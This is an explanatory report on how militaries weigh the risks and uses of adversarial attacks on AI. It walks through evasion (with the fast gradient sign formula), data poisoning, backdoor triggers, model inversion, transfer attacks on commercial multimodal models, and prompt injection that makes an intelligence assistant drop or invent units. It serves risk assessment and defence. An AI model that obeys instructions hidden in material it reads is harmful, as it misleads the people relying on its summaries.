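# How armed forces assess the risks and uses of adversarial attacks on military AI

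## Military deep-learning systems, attacks on them, and the steps of a risk assessment

A deep-learning system is software whose behaviour comes from a many-layered neural network fitted to data rather than from hand-written rules. Armed forces use such systems to find vehicles in drone footage, interpret radar images, sort intercepted signals, guide drones and advise commanders. An adversarial attack is a deliberate manipulation of a learned model's inputs, training data or queries to make it err or reveal information. Computer scientists have studied these attacks intensively since about 2013, mostly in laboratories and on civilian models. A defence ministry has the narrower aim of working out how exposed its own systems are to these attacks and what it would gain by using them against an enemy's systems.

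The two problems describe the same contest with the sides reversed. Here, "defender" means the side that owns the AI system and "attacker" means the side trying to deceive it, regardless of which country each is or which is advancing in the war.

### Where armed forces use deep learning

Much of the work of military deep-learning systems is finding objects in images. A detection model draws a box round each object in a video frame and labels it, for example as a "truck". Synthetic aperture radar, which builds an image from radar echoes gathered along a flight path, works at night and through vegetation, but its images are hard to interpret. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues remarked in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 study from the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, that the long training radar analysts need makes their job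 tempting to automate. In signals intelligence, models identify speakers and transcribe speech from hundreds or thousands of intercepted streams at once. On a drone, a detector can keep tracking a target after jamming has cut the link to the pilot. A decision-support system analyses information and recommends actions, but a person makes the decision.

According to a 2026 commentary in War on the Rocks, a US defence publication, US Central Command generated and prioritised roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign that the United States named Operation Epic Fury. It used the Maven Smart System, a platform made by the software company Palantir, with the language model Claude running inside it. The same commentary gives the most recent public test figures for Maven's accuracy, which date from 2024. In those army evaluations, Maven identified 60 per cent of objects correctly,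 compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Nobody outside the programme can tell whether the gap has since closed. These errors happened with no enemy interfering, so any estimate of what an attack adds has to start from that error rate.

Armed forces use the software because sensors collect more intelligence than people can review. Zhang and colleagues assumed, for their near-future scenario, that people could look at only a small percentage of it. A person would therefore check what the model flags and rarely see the rest.

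*Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023), a report on a workshop of security specialists, lawyers and officials, uses "AI model" for the fitted mathematical object alone and "AI system" for the model together with its sensors, preprocessing software, logical rules and hardware. Most published attacks target models, but armed forces field whole systems, usually with people working alongside them.

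### Five kinds of attack

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) keeps an official taxonomy of attacks on AI systems. The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), sorts attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the model's life at which they occur, and the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. Most of the military discussion concerns five of the many attack types it describes.

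Evasion alters the input to a finished model so that the model gives a wrong answer. The mechanism is the training procedure turned round. To train a network, software computes its loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are, and works out how the loss would change for a small change in each of the network's internal numbers, the weights. It then nudges the weights so that the loss falls. An attacker leaves the weights alone, works out how the loss would change for a small change in each pixel of the image, and nudges the pixels so that the loss rises. The simplest version, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step:

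x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(w, x, y))

Here x is the original image, y its correct label, w the weights, L the loss and ε the largest change the attacker allows in any pixel. Each pixel changes only slightly, but an image may have a million pixels, and each changes in the direction that increases the loss. Other methods search for the smallest change that makes the model assign the image to a class the attacker chooses. Neither approach is much use against a camera that the attacker cannot reach electronically, so physical attacks use only changes that a person can print or paint. Vassilev and colleagues cite researchers who made a classifier misread road signs by putting black and white stickers on them. A military equivalent is an adversarial patch on the roof of a truck, a pattern computed to make a vision model misread the scene that contains it.

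Poisoning corrupts the data from which a model learns. Around 2016, attackers sent Gmail millions of emails designed to shift its spam filter, in the hope that later malicious mail would get through. The filter was vulnerable because Google kept updating it with newly received mail. An army that retrains its detector every few weeks on fresh drone footage is vulnerable in the same way, because the enemy can stage what the drones film. The enemy can do this without changing the labels. Vassilev and colleagues describe "clean-label" attacks, in which the attacker supplies the examples and someone else labels them. Staged footage labeled by the defender's own analysts fits that description.

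A backdoor, also called a Trojan, is a hidden behaviour planted in a model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. In one demonstration, researchers poisoned a face-recognition model so that ordinary objects such as sunglasses or earrings acted as the trigger. Suppose a subcontractor secretly adds pictures of missile launchers with an orange panel, labelled "bus", to a training set. The finished model recognises launchers normally in every acceptance test because no test picture contains the panel. In war, the enemy fits the panels to its launchers, and the model labels them as buses. A backdoor planted through the data therefore requires access to both the training set and the scene. Vassilev and colleagues note that the trigger must also be rare in normal use, or the model's odd behaviour will reveal the backdoor.

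Model inversion recovers information about a model's training data from the model or its outputs. Applied to a face classifier, it produces a likeness of a typical face in a given class, not the stored photographs. Enemy engineers who extracted the model from a captured drone could use model inversion to reconstruct roughly what each class looks like, and so learn which of their own side's vehicles the drone was built to find.

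In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that a language model reads, and the model follows them. This works because the software joins the user's request, the developer's instructions and the document into one stretch of text, and nothing in that text reliably separates instructions from material. Researchers have shown that a malicious email can make an assistant built into a mail program forward the user's other messages to the attacker. Intelligence work consists largely of reading untrusted text, such as captured documents and web pages. A similar instruction hidden in one of these may cause an intelligence assistant to leave a unit out of its summary or invent one. Vassilev and colleagues report that no current defence stops all such attacks, and suggest that designers assume injection is possible wherever a model reads untrusted text.

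### What the attacker has to know

A white-box attack assumes full knowledge of the target model, including its architecture and weights. A black-box attack requires no access to the model's internals. Most real attackers would have partial knowledge. For example, an enemy might know from a trade-fair brochure which family of detector a drone carries, but not which images the detector was trained on.

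One way to attack a model without having a copy of it is to query it, observe its outputs and adjust the input. This takes little effort if the model returns its predictions to any user, and recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical kind because the attacker uses the same interface as any customer. That judgement fits a commercial cloud service better than a weapon. An enemy can drive a truck past a surveillance drone repeatedly, but it does not receive the model's output and has to guess from any shelling that follows whether the truck was detected.

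The other route is transfer, where an attack designed on one model also works against another. The attacker trains a substitute model on whatever data it can gather, runs a white-box attack on the substitute, and uses the result against the real target. Transfer works often enough to be alarming, apparently because models trained for the same task tend to draw similar boundaries between classes. Its success depends on how fragile the target is and how complex the substitute is. In RAND's small image test, an attacker who had to guess both the data and the architecture still caused most of the damage that a fully informed attacker could. Secrecy is therefore a weaker defence, but it still helps, because each missing fact forces the attacker to gather and label more data and do more training.

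### Hiding targets and flooding analysts

An attacker may want the system to miss a real target (a false negative), which amounts to hiding the target, or to report a target that does not exist (a false positive), which amounts to laying a decoy.

Decoys that trigger false positives can make a force miss real targets, because its analysts have time to check only so many alerts. In an invented example, a team can check 100 alerts a day. On a normal day the detector raises 60, of which 40 are real launchers and 20 are mistakes, and the team checks them all. The enemy then spreads out 200 cheap objects that the detector reports as launchers. The team now faces 260 alerts, and if it checks them in no particular order, it reaches about 15 of the 40 real launchers. The other 25 go unchecked, even though none were camouflaged and the detector found them all.

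A decoy can be recognized as soon as somebody inspects it, and Zhang and colleagues point out that the defender can then use such decoys to retrain the system. A successful concealment leaves no alert to inspect. The RAND team tested only concealment and left decoys to later research, because time and money were limited and its sponsor preferred that choice. Its conclusion that attacks of this kind pose less risk to US military applications than academic work implies therefore applies only to attempts to hide objects.

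### Four questions and a chain of five links

A catalogue of attacks is not an assessment. Vassilev and colleagues deliberately leave aside how an organisation should decide whether to develop or use a system in light of the attacks they list, on the ground that tolerable risk depends on the application. Zhang and colleagues supply part of what is missing. They advise an assessor to consider how the AI system supports the mission and how well it has to perform for that purpose, and then to put four questions:

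1. Does the attacker want to interfere with this mission or system?
2. What can the attacker plausibly do to influence the AI's outputs?
3. What would that cost the attacker?
4. What can the defender do about it, and at what cost?

The first question rules out many theoretical vulnerabilities. Participants in the workshop that Musser and colleagues describe expected attacks to be most common where defeating a model earns private hackers money or gives a state a strategic advantage. A model that predicts demand for spare parts in peacetime may be easy to fool but give an enemy little reason to attack it.

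Money is the smaller part of the burden on the attacker, who must also do intelligence work, obtain training data, and fit patterns to vehicles in the field. The attacker also risks exposure, because an odd pattern visible to any reconnaissance aircraft may attract the attention it was meant to avoid.

Sources differ on how easily a defender can fix a model after an attack. Zhang and colleagues hold that once the defender has noticed an attack, updating the model against that specific example is often trivial. Musser and colleagues warn that a fix may require expensive retraining, may lower the model's performance on ordinary inputs, and may sometimes be impossible. These views are compatible, because a detector can quickly be taught to ignore one captured pattern, but nobody has solved the problem of making it resistant to all patterns of that kind. In practice, the outcome depends on how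 fast the defender notices the attack. In RAND's sketch of the response cycle, developing a countermeasure takes days to weeks, a software update takes hours and retraining people takes weeks, while the time to detection is "highly variable" and depends on luck, spot checks and statistical alarms. Software is unlikely to shorten detection time reliably, because detecting adversarial inputs is as hard as classifying them robustly, according to a proof cited by Vassilev and colleagues.

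An assessor who wants to compare systems or find the cheapest place to intervene can go further than Zhang and colleagues and rearrange the four questions as a chain of events, all of which must happen before an attack does harm.

- Intent: the enemy knows or guesses that an AI system is at work and decides to attack it.
- Access and knowledge: it obtains what the attack needs, such as a good substitute model or a way into the training data.
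- Effect in the field: the attack works on the real sensor, at the real distance and angle, in the weather of the day.
- Escape from detection: no other sensor, statistical check or human being corrects the error in time.
- Consequence: the error changes what the force does, and the change costs something.

A laboratory result on its own is weak evidence of risk because it measures only part of one link in the chain. In an experiment where an attack succeeds 95 times in 100, the attacker usually starts with access, the altered image goes straight into the model, and there is no second sensor or analyst.

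### A worked example

Suppose a brigade uses drones with onboard detectors to find an enemy's 20 mobile air-defence launchers. The assessor fears that the enemy will print adversarial patterns and fix them to the launchers. All the numbers here are invented for illustration. Each probability assumes that the events in the rows above it have happened.

| Link | What has to happen | Illustrative value |
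|---|---|---|
| Intent | The enemy decides to attack the detector | 0.8 |
| Access and knowledge | It builds a good enough substitute model | 0.5 |
| Effect in the field | The pattern makes the detector miss a launcher | 0.3 |
| Escape from detection | Radar, signals and analysts miss it too | 0.5 |
| Consequence | Average loss per launcher that escapes | 0.5 aircraft |

The chance that a given launcher escapes because of the pattern is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.06. For 20 launchers, this gives an expected 1.2 escapes and 0.6 aircraft lost in the month.

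In this calculation, intent and access apply to all the launchers together, because the enemy either has a substitute model and the will to use it or does not. The brigade therefore has a 60 per cent chance of losing nothing to patterns and a 40 per cent chance of losing about 1.5 aircraft. If the pattern also works on all the launchers or on none, because they stand in the same terrain under the same light, and the other sensors still catch half of those it hides, the odds become 88 per cent for no loss and 12 per cent for a loss of five aircraft. The average loss is still 0.6 aircraft, but a commander would plan differently for each case. Using copies of a single model across a whole fleet makes the last case more likely. Locally adapted or frequently updated versions have the opposite effect, according to Musser and colleagues, because an attack that beats one version may not work on the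 next.

### Why fixed probabilities mislead, and what to measure instead

A more serious problem is that the table assumes the likelihood of an attack does not depend on how the defender prepares. That assumption is reasonable for some hazards. In *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management*, Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues (2021) at the US Naval Postgraduate School applied a conventional risk framework to AI aids for air and missile defence. They worked through scenarios of ballistic missile defence, ship self-defence and area defence, listed the ways in which the aids could fail, and graded each failure as a low, moderate or high risk. Their hazards included faulty or outdated training data, operators who distrust the machine, and two aids that recommend conflicting actions. The assumption holds for outdated training data, for example, because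 it does not become more common when the navy prepares for other hazards.

An enemy compares its options and takes the one that serves it best, so the value for intent depends on all the values below it in the table. Every competent enemy would use the printed pattern if it hid nine launchers in ten, but hardly any would if it hid one in fifty. An assessor who lowers one value and leaves the others unchanged is in effect assuming that the enemy will not react.

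The table shows how far this can distort a decision by listing four options of equal cost for the enemy in the example. The figures for the two options that exploit the AI assume that the enemy has the substitute model they require. The aircraft column is again for 20 launchers at half an aircraft each.

| Enemy's option | Exploits the AI? | Added chance that a launcher escapes | Aircraft lost in the month |
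|---|---|---|---|
| Nets and tree cover | No | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| Inflatable decoys | No | 0.20 | 2.0 |
| Printed pattern on each launcher | Yes | 0.15 | 1.5 |
| Painted sheets that the detector reports as launchers | Yes | 0.35 | 3.5 |

If the defender pays to harden its detector against printed patterns, and the chance that a pattern works falls from 0.3 to 0.05, it saves no aircraft. An enemy with these options would never have used the pattern, because nets do better for the same money. The simple chain wrongly shows a saving of half an aircraft a month, with the expected loss falling from 0.6 to 0.1. It also leaves out the painted sheets, which do more damage than anything else on the list.

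The useful quantity is marginal risk: the harm that an attacker can do by exploiting the AI, beyond what ordinary deception, jamming or hacking would achieve at the same cost. In symbols, for a given budget,

marginal risk = (harm from the attacker's best option of any kind) − (harm from its best option that does not exploit the AI)

It cannot fall below zero, since an attacker can always leave the AI alone. In the example it is 3.5 − 2.5 = 1 aircraft a month if the enemy has a substitute model, and zero otherwise. If the two cases are equally likely, the expected value is half an aircraft a month. The defender can reduce this by countering the sheets, perhaps with more reviewers or a second sensor, or by making a substitute model harder to build. The assessor still needs the five links, because each option has to be run through them to fill in the table. Combinations, such as nets with patterns,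 count as separate options.

Some evidence suggests that attackers do reason this way. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages that marked some 4,600 samples as uncertain. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, and none had used optimisation. This sample probably overrepresents crude attacks, since an attack good enough to make the detector confidently wrong would not have been marked uncertain. But an identity-verification service used by US state agencies saw similar attacks. In the second half of 2020, it counted more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks with masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. A man later charged with fraud had got past it by wearing wigs. In RAND's audio tests, too, static and a slightly lower sampling rate confused a speaker-identification model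 more than a sophisticated computed attack did.

Zhang and colleagues at RAND use the same reasoning to set aside whole classes of attack. To alter pixels after they leave the camera, an enemy must already be inside the defender's network, where it could do far more damage than misleading a classifier. An enemy that can transmit false echoes into a radar image can deceive both the human analyst and the model, so it gains nothing by using noise that deceives only the model. The radar argument is hard to fault, but the network argument is weaker because an intruder may prefer subtle, lasting distortion to destruction that reveals the intrusion. Zhang and colleagues mention that subtle changes to data would let the intruder stay. They left digital delivery out of the study, so its marginal risk is unknown.

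An estimate of marginal risk covers only the options that somebody has thought of, and researchers have a poor record of anticipating attacks on AI. One research team designed attacks tailored to 13 published defences and got round all of them. The estimate will therefore tend to be too low if the assessor has missed an attack on the AI, and too high if the assessor has missed an ordinary trick. Marginal risk also doesn't settle whether to use the AI, because it compares two ways of attacking a defender who already has it. That decision depends on how well the defender would do with and without the AI. The brigade with the vulnerable detector might find 30 launchers a month with it and 10 without it, in which case the detector is worth using even if painted sheets hide a few launchers from it.

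The boundary of "exploiting the AI" is also less clear than it appears in the formula. Musser and colleagues give the example of sunglasses, which interfere with face recognition whether or not the wearer intends it. Similarly, mud on a truck, or a net hung by a crew that knows nothing about neural networks, may confuse a detector more than it would confuse a person. The crew's intent hardly matters for the defender's planning. A practical test is whether the same trick, with the same resources, would have worked as well on the human analysts whom the software replaced. Any effect beyond what it would have had on them is part of the marginal risk.

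### The same chain read from the attacker's side

A force considering an attack on an adversary's AI can use the same five links and the same subtraction. It decides the intent itself, its intelligence services have to obtain access, and the consequence counts as a gain. The important figure is how much more the attack would achieve than nets, decoys or jamming bought with the same money. For the enemy in the example, the second table shows that painted sheets are worth one more aircraft a month than nets if its substitute model is good, and that patterns are worth less than nets whether or not the model is good. A full calculation also has to include the harm from a failed attack and from revealing the method.

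The defender and the attacker lack different information. The defender has the model and can run a white-box test, which shows how bad that type of attack could be if the enemy knew everything about the model, but it has to guess the enemy's intentions and means. The attacker knows its own intentions but has to guess at the model and test its patterns on a substitute. Patterns usually work better on the substitute than on the real target, so the attacker tends to overestimate them. It may also never learn whether the attack worked, because a launcher could survive the month thanks to the pattern, cloud cover, or a drone flying elsewhere.

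According to Zhang and colleagues, an attack can be used only once if the defender discovers it, because engineers can easily train a model against a known example. An attacker therefore has reason to save the method until blinding the other side for a few hours would help most. A defender that has seen no attacks in peacetime cannot take their absence as evidence that its adversaries have little intent to attack.

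## Laboratory experiments on deceptive inputs

Most published evidence on evasion comes from computer experiments. Researchers train or download a model, alter its test inputs and count the extra mistakes. The count is more useful to an assessor when the laboratory's model, data and method of delivering the altered inputs closely resemble the real ones.

### Why tiny changes add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method and offered an explanation of why it works. The gradient is the list of slopes that shows how fast the loss rises with each pixel's value. The method uses only the sign of each slope, moving every pixel by the same small distance, ε, in the direction that raises the loss.

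The explanation starts from the simplest possible model, which multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. If each input number may move by at most ε, the score rises most when every number moves in the direction of its own weight's sign. The total rise is

ε × m × n

where n is the count of input numbers and m is the average size of a weight. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers. Suppose they run from 0 to 1, ε is 0.03 and every weight has a size of 0.1. The score then rises by about 9.2, while random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift it by less than 0.2. Larger images make the attack easier, because n grows and ε does not have to.

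Goodfellow and colleagues argued that common deep networks respond to small changes in their input almost as a weighted sum would, because engineers build them from parts that are easy to train. On a public set of handwritten digits, one of their networks misread 89.4 per cent of the altered images, although people could still read them. The network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6 per cent, so a defender cannot rely on a low confidence score to reveal an attack.

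### What each piece of knowledge is worth

Zhang and colleagues at RAND used this method in 2022 to measure how much less effective an attack becomes with each fact the attacker lacks. They trained a small classifier on CIFAR-10, a public collection of about 60,000 tiny photographs of ten kinds of object, such as cars, dogs and ships. The classifier labelled 73 per cent of unaltered test images correctly. The team then attacked it five times. The attacker trained a substitute unless it had the model itself. The team assumed that the attacker guessed wrong about any fact it lacked.

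| What the attacker has | Accuracy on attacked images |
|---|---|
| The model itself, with its weights (white-box) | 8% |
| The training data and the architecture | 10% |
| The architecture only | 15% |
| The training data only | 16% |
| None of these (black-box) | 18% |

Random guessing among ten equally common classes would score 10 per cent. The white-box attack, in which the attacker knew the most, cut the classifier's accuracy by 65 percentage points, to below that level. When everything was kept secret from the attacker, accuracy fell by 55 points, to slightly above it. Zhang and colleagues judged that either attack would disrupt operations.

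The paper advises defenders to give priority to protecting the weights and the training data. Its results support protecting the weights better than protecting the data, since the attacker who knew only the architecture did slightly more damage than the one who had only the data. That difference was one point in a single experiment and may be chance. The stronger reason to guard the data is that an attacker without it has to do more work.

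The black-box attack may have worked so well because the images in CIFAR-10 are very alike, so any substitute model trained on similar pictures closely resembles the target. The RAND team raised this possibility and tested it by blurring the attacker's training images to imitate a different sensor. The classifier's accuracy under attack was then 20 per cent instead of 18. A blur is a smaller change than the difference between an enemy's own photographs and the footage from a particular drone camera. Later work on larger models found that attacks lost more of their effectiveness when the attacker knew less about the target. *ADVEDM* (2025), a study of attacks on vision-language models that control robots, tried two methods on commercial models whose internals the attacker could not see. Success fell by roughly 20 and 30 per cent compared with attacks that had partial knowledge.

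### Reflectors in simulated radar images

The same RAND study tested a much cruder way of disrupting a radar model, using a corner reflector, which is a set of three metal plates at right angles that sends radar pulses straight back to the sensor. A foot-wide reflector can look as large to the radar as an object of 500 square metres. The team trained a detector to find and name ten types of military vehicle in synthetic aperture radar images, then computed the echo of a one-foot reflector and added it to the test images.

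The team scored the detector by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when the detector draws boxes in the right place and names the vehicles correctly. The detector scored 57 without reflectors and 32 with a reflector at the centre of each vehicle. Reflectors scattered at random over the scene left the score at 57. After the team retrained the detector on images with centred reflectors, it scored 56 against them.

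Zhang and colleagues concluded that hiding a vehicle this way is a poor tactic because retraining the model undoes the effect and bright spots attract attention. Both points have some force, but the retrained model was tested only on the reflector it had learned from, in the same position. The team expected that a larger reflector, or several together, could cover the vehicle entirely. That would also hide the vehicle from a human analyst, so it would add nothing to marginal risk. The effect of the one-foot reflector is harder to judge because nobody showed the altered images to radar analysts. It is therefore unclear how much of the 25-point fall came from a weakness in the model and how much from an obstruction that would have troubled anyone.

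### What the audio experiment says about marginal risk

For signals intelligence, the RAND team imagined an enemy who cannot prevent interception but wants to stop software from recognising who is speaking. They used Mandarin Chinese voice clips from 100 speakers and a public speaker-identification model, which named the right speaker 82 per cent of the time on average. The sophisticated attack, published by the computer scientists Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner in 2018, adds computed noise, too faint for a listener to notice, that makes a transcription model write down a sentence of the attacker's choice. In RAND's trial, the model transcribed a recording of "we plan on retreating" as "continue forward".

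This attack lowered the accuracy of speaker identification from 82 to 70 per cent. Turning down the volume lowered it to 75 per cent, adding ordinary static lowered it to 56 per cent, and reducing the sampling rate lowered it to 32 per cent. A 10 per cent cut in the sampling rate, which listeners could not hear, was enough to reduce accuracy seriously.

The comparison somewhat disadvantaged the computed attack, because Carlini and Wagner designed it to fool transcription and the RAND team tested it against a model that identifies speakers. The team confirmed that it can succeed every time against transcription, and an attack computed for speaker identification would probably have done better than 70 per cent. Even so, an enemy choosing from these four options would have had no reason to go to the trouble of computing an attack.

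Zhang and colleagues took this as a sign that sophisticated attacks matter less than the research literature suggests. They are right about the attacker's budget, but the result should worry defenders. An inaudible change in sampling rate cut the model's accuracy by 50 points. The change would not have misled human listeners, so it counts towards the marginal risk of using the model. In this experiment, relying on the model added far more danger than the gradient calculation did.

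The ranking can also change once the defender reacts, for example by training the model on many sampling rates or reducing every recording to the lowest rate. When the team plotted the clips by their main statistical features, the crude alterations formed separate clusters, whereas the computed attack was much harder to distinguish. A defender who blocks the crude alterations may therefore leave the computed attack as the best remaining option.

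Zhang and colleagues at RAND discounted the attack mainly because it would be hard to carry out. It required full knowledge of the model, and the noise of a microphone and a radio link was enough to ruin it. When they sent clips over a real radio, even the unaltered ones arrived with too much static for the transcription software to work. But they warned that such attacks were maturing, citing FAKEBOB, a 2021 method that needs only the model's answers to queries and also works through a loudspeaker. Its inventors reported success rates of 34 to 68 per cent when they transferred the attack to other models and 70 to 100 per cent over the air. Zhang and colleagues wrote that attacks of this sort "could be approaching operational relevance", but noted that researchers usually test them in a quiet room with the loudspeaker beside the microphone.

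Later research has reduced the delivery problem but not solved it. Protopopov (2026), in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, reports that attacks that still work when played aloud are typically audible to people, and looks for ways to make them less so. Being audible matters less in intelligence work, where software may monitor hundreds of streams that nobody is listening to. Simple methods can also work. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) describes a lightweight signal-processing attack that, when played aloud, got past both a speaker-verification model and the detector meant to catch fake voices.

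### What the defences cost

Keeping a model secret does not reduce its accuracy, but it gives little protection. The other model-level defences usually make the model perform worse at its ordinary task.

A defender that fears the enemy will obtain its model, perhaps from a crashed drone, can divide its training data, train several models and keep all but one in reserve. After a theft it deploys a spare, which turns the enemy's white-box attack into a black-box one. On RAND's figures, this is usually not worth doing. Under a black-box attack, one model trained on all the data kept 18 per cent accuracy, but three models each trained on a third of the data kept only 10 to 12 per cent. Keeping spares therefore raises accuracy under attack from 8 per cent to at most 12 after a theft, but lowers it by 6 to 8 points while no theft has occurred. Zhang and colleagues would consider spares only where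 a white-box attack is very likely.

Preprocessing changes the input before it reaches the model. In an extreme version, the RAND team shuffled the pixels of every image in a fixed secret order. Attacks then did much less damage, however much the attacker knew about the model. But shuffling also scatters the small local structures, such as edges, that image networks rely on, and the model's accuracy fell by 20 per cent.

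Adversarial training adds attacked examples to the training set. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to each original image and an altered copy, and recomputed the copies as the model changed. Their digit classifier's error rate on attacked images fell from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. Training with random noise of the same size barely helped. The adversarially trained model also made slightly fewer mistakes on unaltered digits. When an attack succeeded, however, its confidence in the wrong answer still averaged 81.4 per cent.

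On more varied images, adversarial training tends to reduce accuracy on unaltered inputs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained classifiers with ordinary ones on four standard tests. The most robust model for CIFAR-10 correctly labels 93.6 per cent of unaltered images, and 75.28 per cent when a standard set of attacks may change each colour value by up to about 3 per cent of its range. The best ordinary model correctly labels 99.5 per cent of unaltered images. Part of such a gap comes from differences in design, so Bunzel also compared adversarially trained models with ordinary ones that had the same or a similar architecture. The average loss in accuracy then ranged from 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points, depending on the test. Only two adversarially trained models were more accurate than their ordinary counterparts, both by less than half a point.

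Whether that price is worth paying depends on how often the enemy attacks. If hardening costs c points on ordinary images and gains g points on attacked ones, it raises overall accuracy only when the attacked share of images is larger than

c / (c + g)

For the best CIFAR-10 model, c is 5.9. If an ordinary model would get nothing right under the same attack, g is 75.3, and the threshold is about 7 per cent of images. Most drone footage shows fields and civilian traffic, so the enemy's patterns might never appear in that much of it. But the enemy would put its patterns on launchers before trucks, and missing a launcher does more harm than mislabelling a van. An assessor who weights errors by the harm they do may therefore find hardening worthwhile at a much lower rate of attack.

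A robustness score also depends on the attack used to measure it. One hardened network listed in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) correctly labels 86 per cent of clean CIFAR-10 images and between 48 and 60 per cent of attacked ones, depending on the attack method. All these benchmarks measure resistance to faint changes across the whole image. An adversarial patch changes a small area as strongly as the printer allows, so a good score on these benchmarks does not guarantee resistance to patches.

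Defences for radar recognition may have other drawbacks. *ARMOR: Robust and Efficient CNN-Based SAR ATR* (2026) notes that adversarial training often requires a wider or deeper network, which takes more computing for every image. On a drone with a small processor and battery, that can slow detection. Defences need not reduce accuracy, however. In *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (2026), Brignac, Tian and colleagues modified an established defence in which the model classifies many noisy copies of an image and averages the answers. They replaced the noisy copies with synthetic views of the same target under different radar geometries. Their classifier resisted several attacks better and was also more accurate on unaltered images, probably because a plausible second view, unlike noise, carries real information about the target.

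### Attacks on current multimodal models

RAND's classifier had a few layers and chose among ten labels. Armed forces now also use multimodal models, which take both images and text as input and answer in free-form text. Developers keep the weights of the strongest models secret, so outsiders have to design an attack on a different model and then use it against the target.

The usual method begins with two pictures, the source image that the attacker wants to disguise and a target image that it wants the model to describe instead. It relies on openly available vision encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers representing its content. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, state the aim as finding the change δ, with no component larger than ε, that minimises

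Σₘ Dₘ( fₘ(x + δ), fₘ(x_target) )

Here x is the source image, fₘ is one of several open encoders, and Dₘ measures the distance between the two lists of numbers that encoder produces. Unlike the fast gradient sign method, which moves an image away from the right answer, this method moves it towards a chosen wrong one. Using several encoders at once makes the change less likely to depend on the quirks of any one of them, and more likely to work on an encoder the attacker has never seen.

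Altered images can fool current commercial systems, at least some of the time. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows selected examples from OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, all used through their ordinary browser pages. All three described an altered photograph of a panda as a dog, and one of a pizza as elephants in their natural surroundings. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports success rates of 69.2 per cent on Claude 4.6 and 76.5 per cent on the newer Claude 4.7.

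Other reported success rates are far lower, partly because researchers set different thresholds for how closely the model's answer must match the target. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) includes results under a strict threshold, a similarity of at least 0.9 out of 1. Its best attack succeeded 3.3 per cent of the time on GPT-5.2 and 12.1 per cent on Claude Opus 4.6 under that threshold. Letting the models reason before they answered made no consistent difference, as the rate rose to 15.0 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 but fell from 3.8 to 3.3 per cent for GPT-5.4. By contrast, *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* uses a threshold of 0.3 in its tests of defences.

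For an enemy, hiding a launcher is easier than meeting the strict rule, because any description that omits the launcher is enough. The average similarity for Claude Opus 4.6 was 0.61, which suggests that many answers moved partway towards the target. A better test for military purposes would count how often the model leaves out the object that matters.

Newer models are not reliably harder to fool. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) found that small GPT-5-series models resisted transferred attacks better than their GPT-4.1 predecessors, but the two Claude results above suggest the opposite. Assessors therefore have to test the version the force will use.

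All these attacks alter the image file itself. RAND's objection that this requires a break-in is reasonable for a camera on the defender's own drone. But intelligence services also collect pictures from social media, news sites and captured phones, and an enemy can alter those files before anyone collects them, without a break-in. The alteration still has to survive compression and resizing, but this obstacle is much lower than the one for a military sensor, so an assessor should treat the two cases separately.

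### Aerial, satellite and radar recognition

*GeoThreat* (2026) also applies targeted transfer attacks to vision-language models that interpret satellite and aerial images. *ColorFD* (2026) tries to make detectors miss aircraft, without access to the detectors' internals. It changes the input slightly and observes how the output changes to estimate the gradients that a white-box attacker would calculate directly. The test used 100 public images containing 407 aircraft. An enemy attacking a military detector would have to query a substitute instead.

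*ARMOR: Manifold-Oriented Training for Adversarially Robust Aerial Object Detection* (2026), which is unrelated to the radar paper with the same acronym, tested car detectors against an attacker who knows the defence and designs patches to beat it. This is the right test because defences that stop only attackers who don't know about them tend to fail once the enemy learns of them. In the paper's sample images, the rival defences missed the cars entirely, while the new one detected them with an average confidence of 0.62, above the usual threshold of 0.50. The evidence is limited to 843 images from a video feed of a single street, and the detector may do worse elsewhere. The researchers trained on the first 780 images and tested on the last 63.

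*SRAW-Attack* (2026) reports that large networks designed for ordinary photographs often rely on the background when they classify radar images, because the backgrounds in the data are so uniform. Such a network can seem robust to an attack on the vehicle's own echo, since it hardly uses that echo to classify the image. The paper calls this "negative robustness", and its attack concentrates the distortion in the background instead. The finding casts doubt on the network's ordinary accuracy as well as its resistance to attack. A network that recognises a missile launcher by the field around it may fail when the launcher moves, even without an adversarial attack.

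When the RAND study appeared, published attacks on radar classifiers altered only the digital image. *SAIPAS* (2025) simulates physical attacks designed to keep working as the radar's viewing angle changes. This addresses one practical objection, but the simulation does not test how hard it would be to build a real object and keep it in place.

### From public images to fielded systems

Public data sets make recognition easier than it is in war. The standard public radar collection consists of cropped images, each centred on a vehicle, which researchers have classified with more than 99 per cent accuracy. RAND's detector, which had to find the same vehicles in wider scenes, scored 57. The two scores use different scales, but much of the gap comes from the harder task. Even the wider scenes were composites, because the project lacked the computing power to generate realistic ones. An attack's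 success rate on cropped images is therefore a poor guide to how well it would work against a sensor that has to search a landscape.

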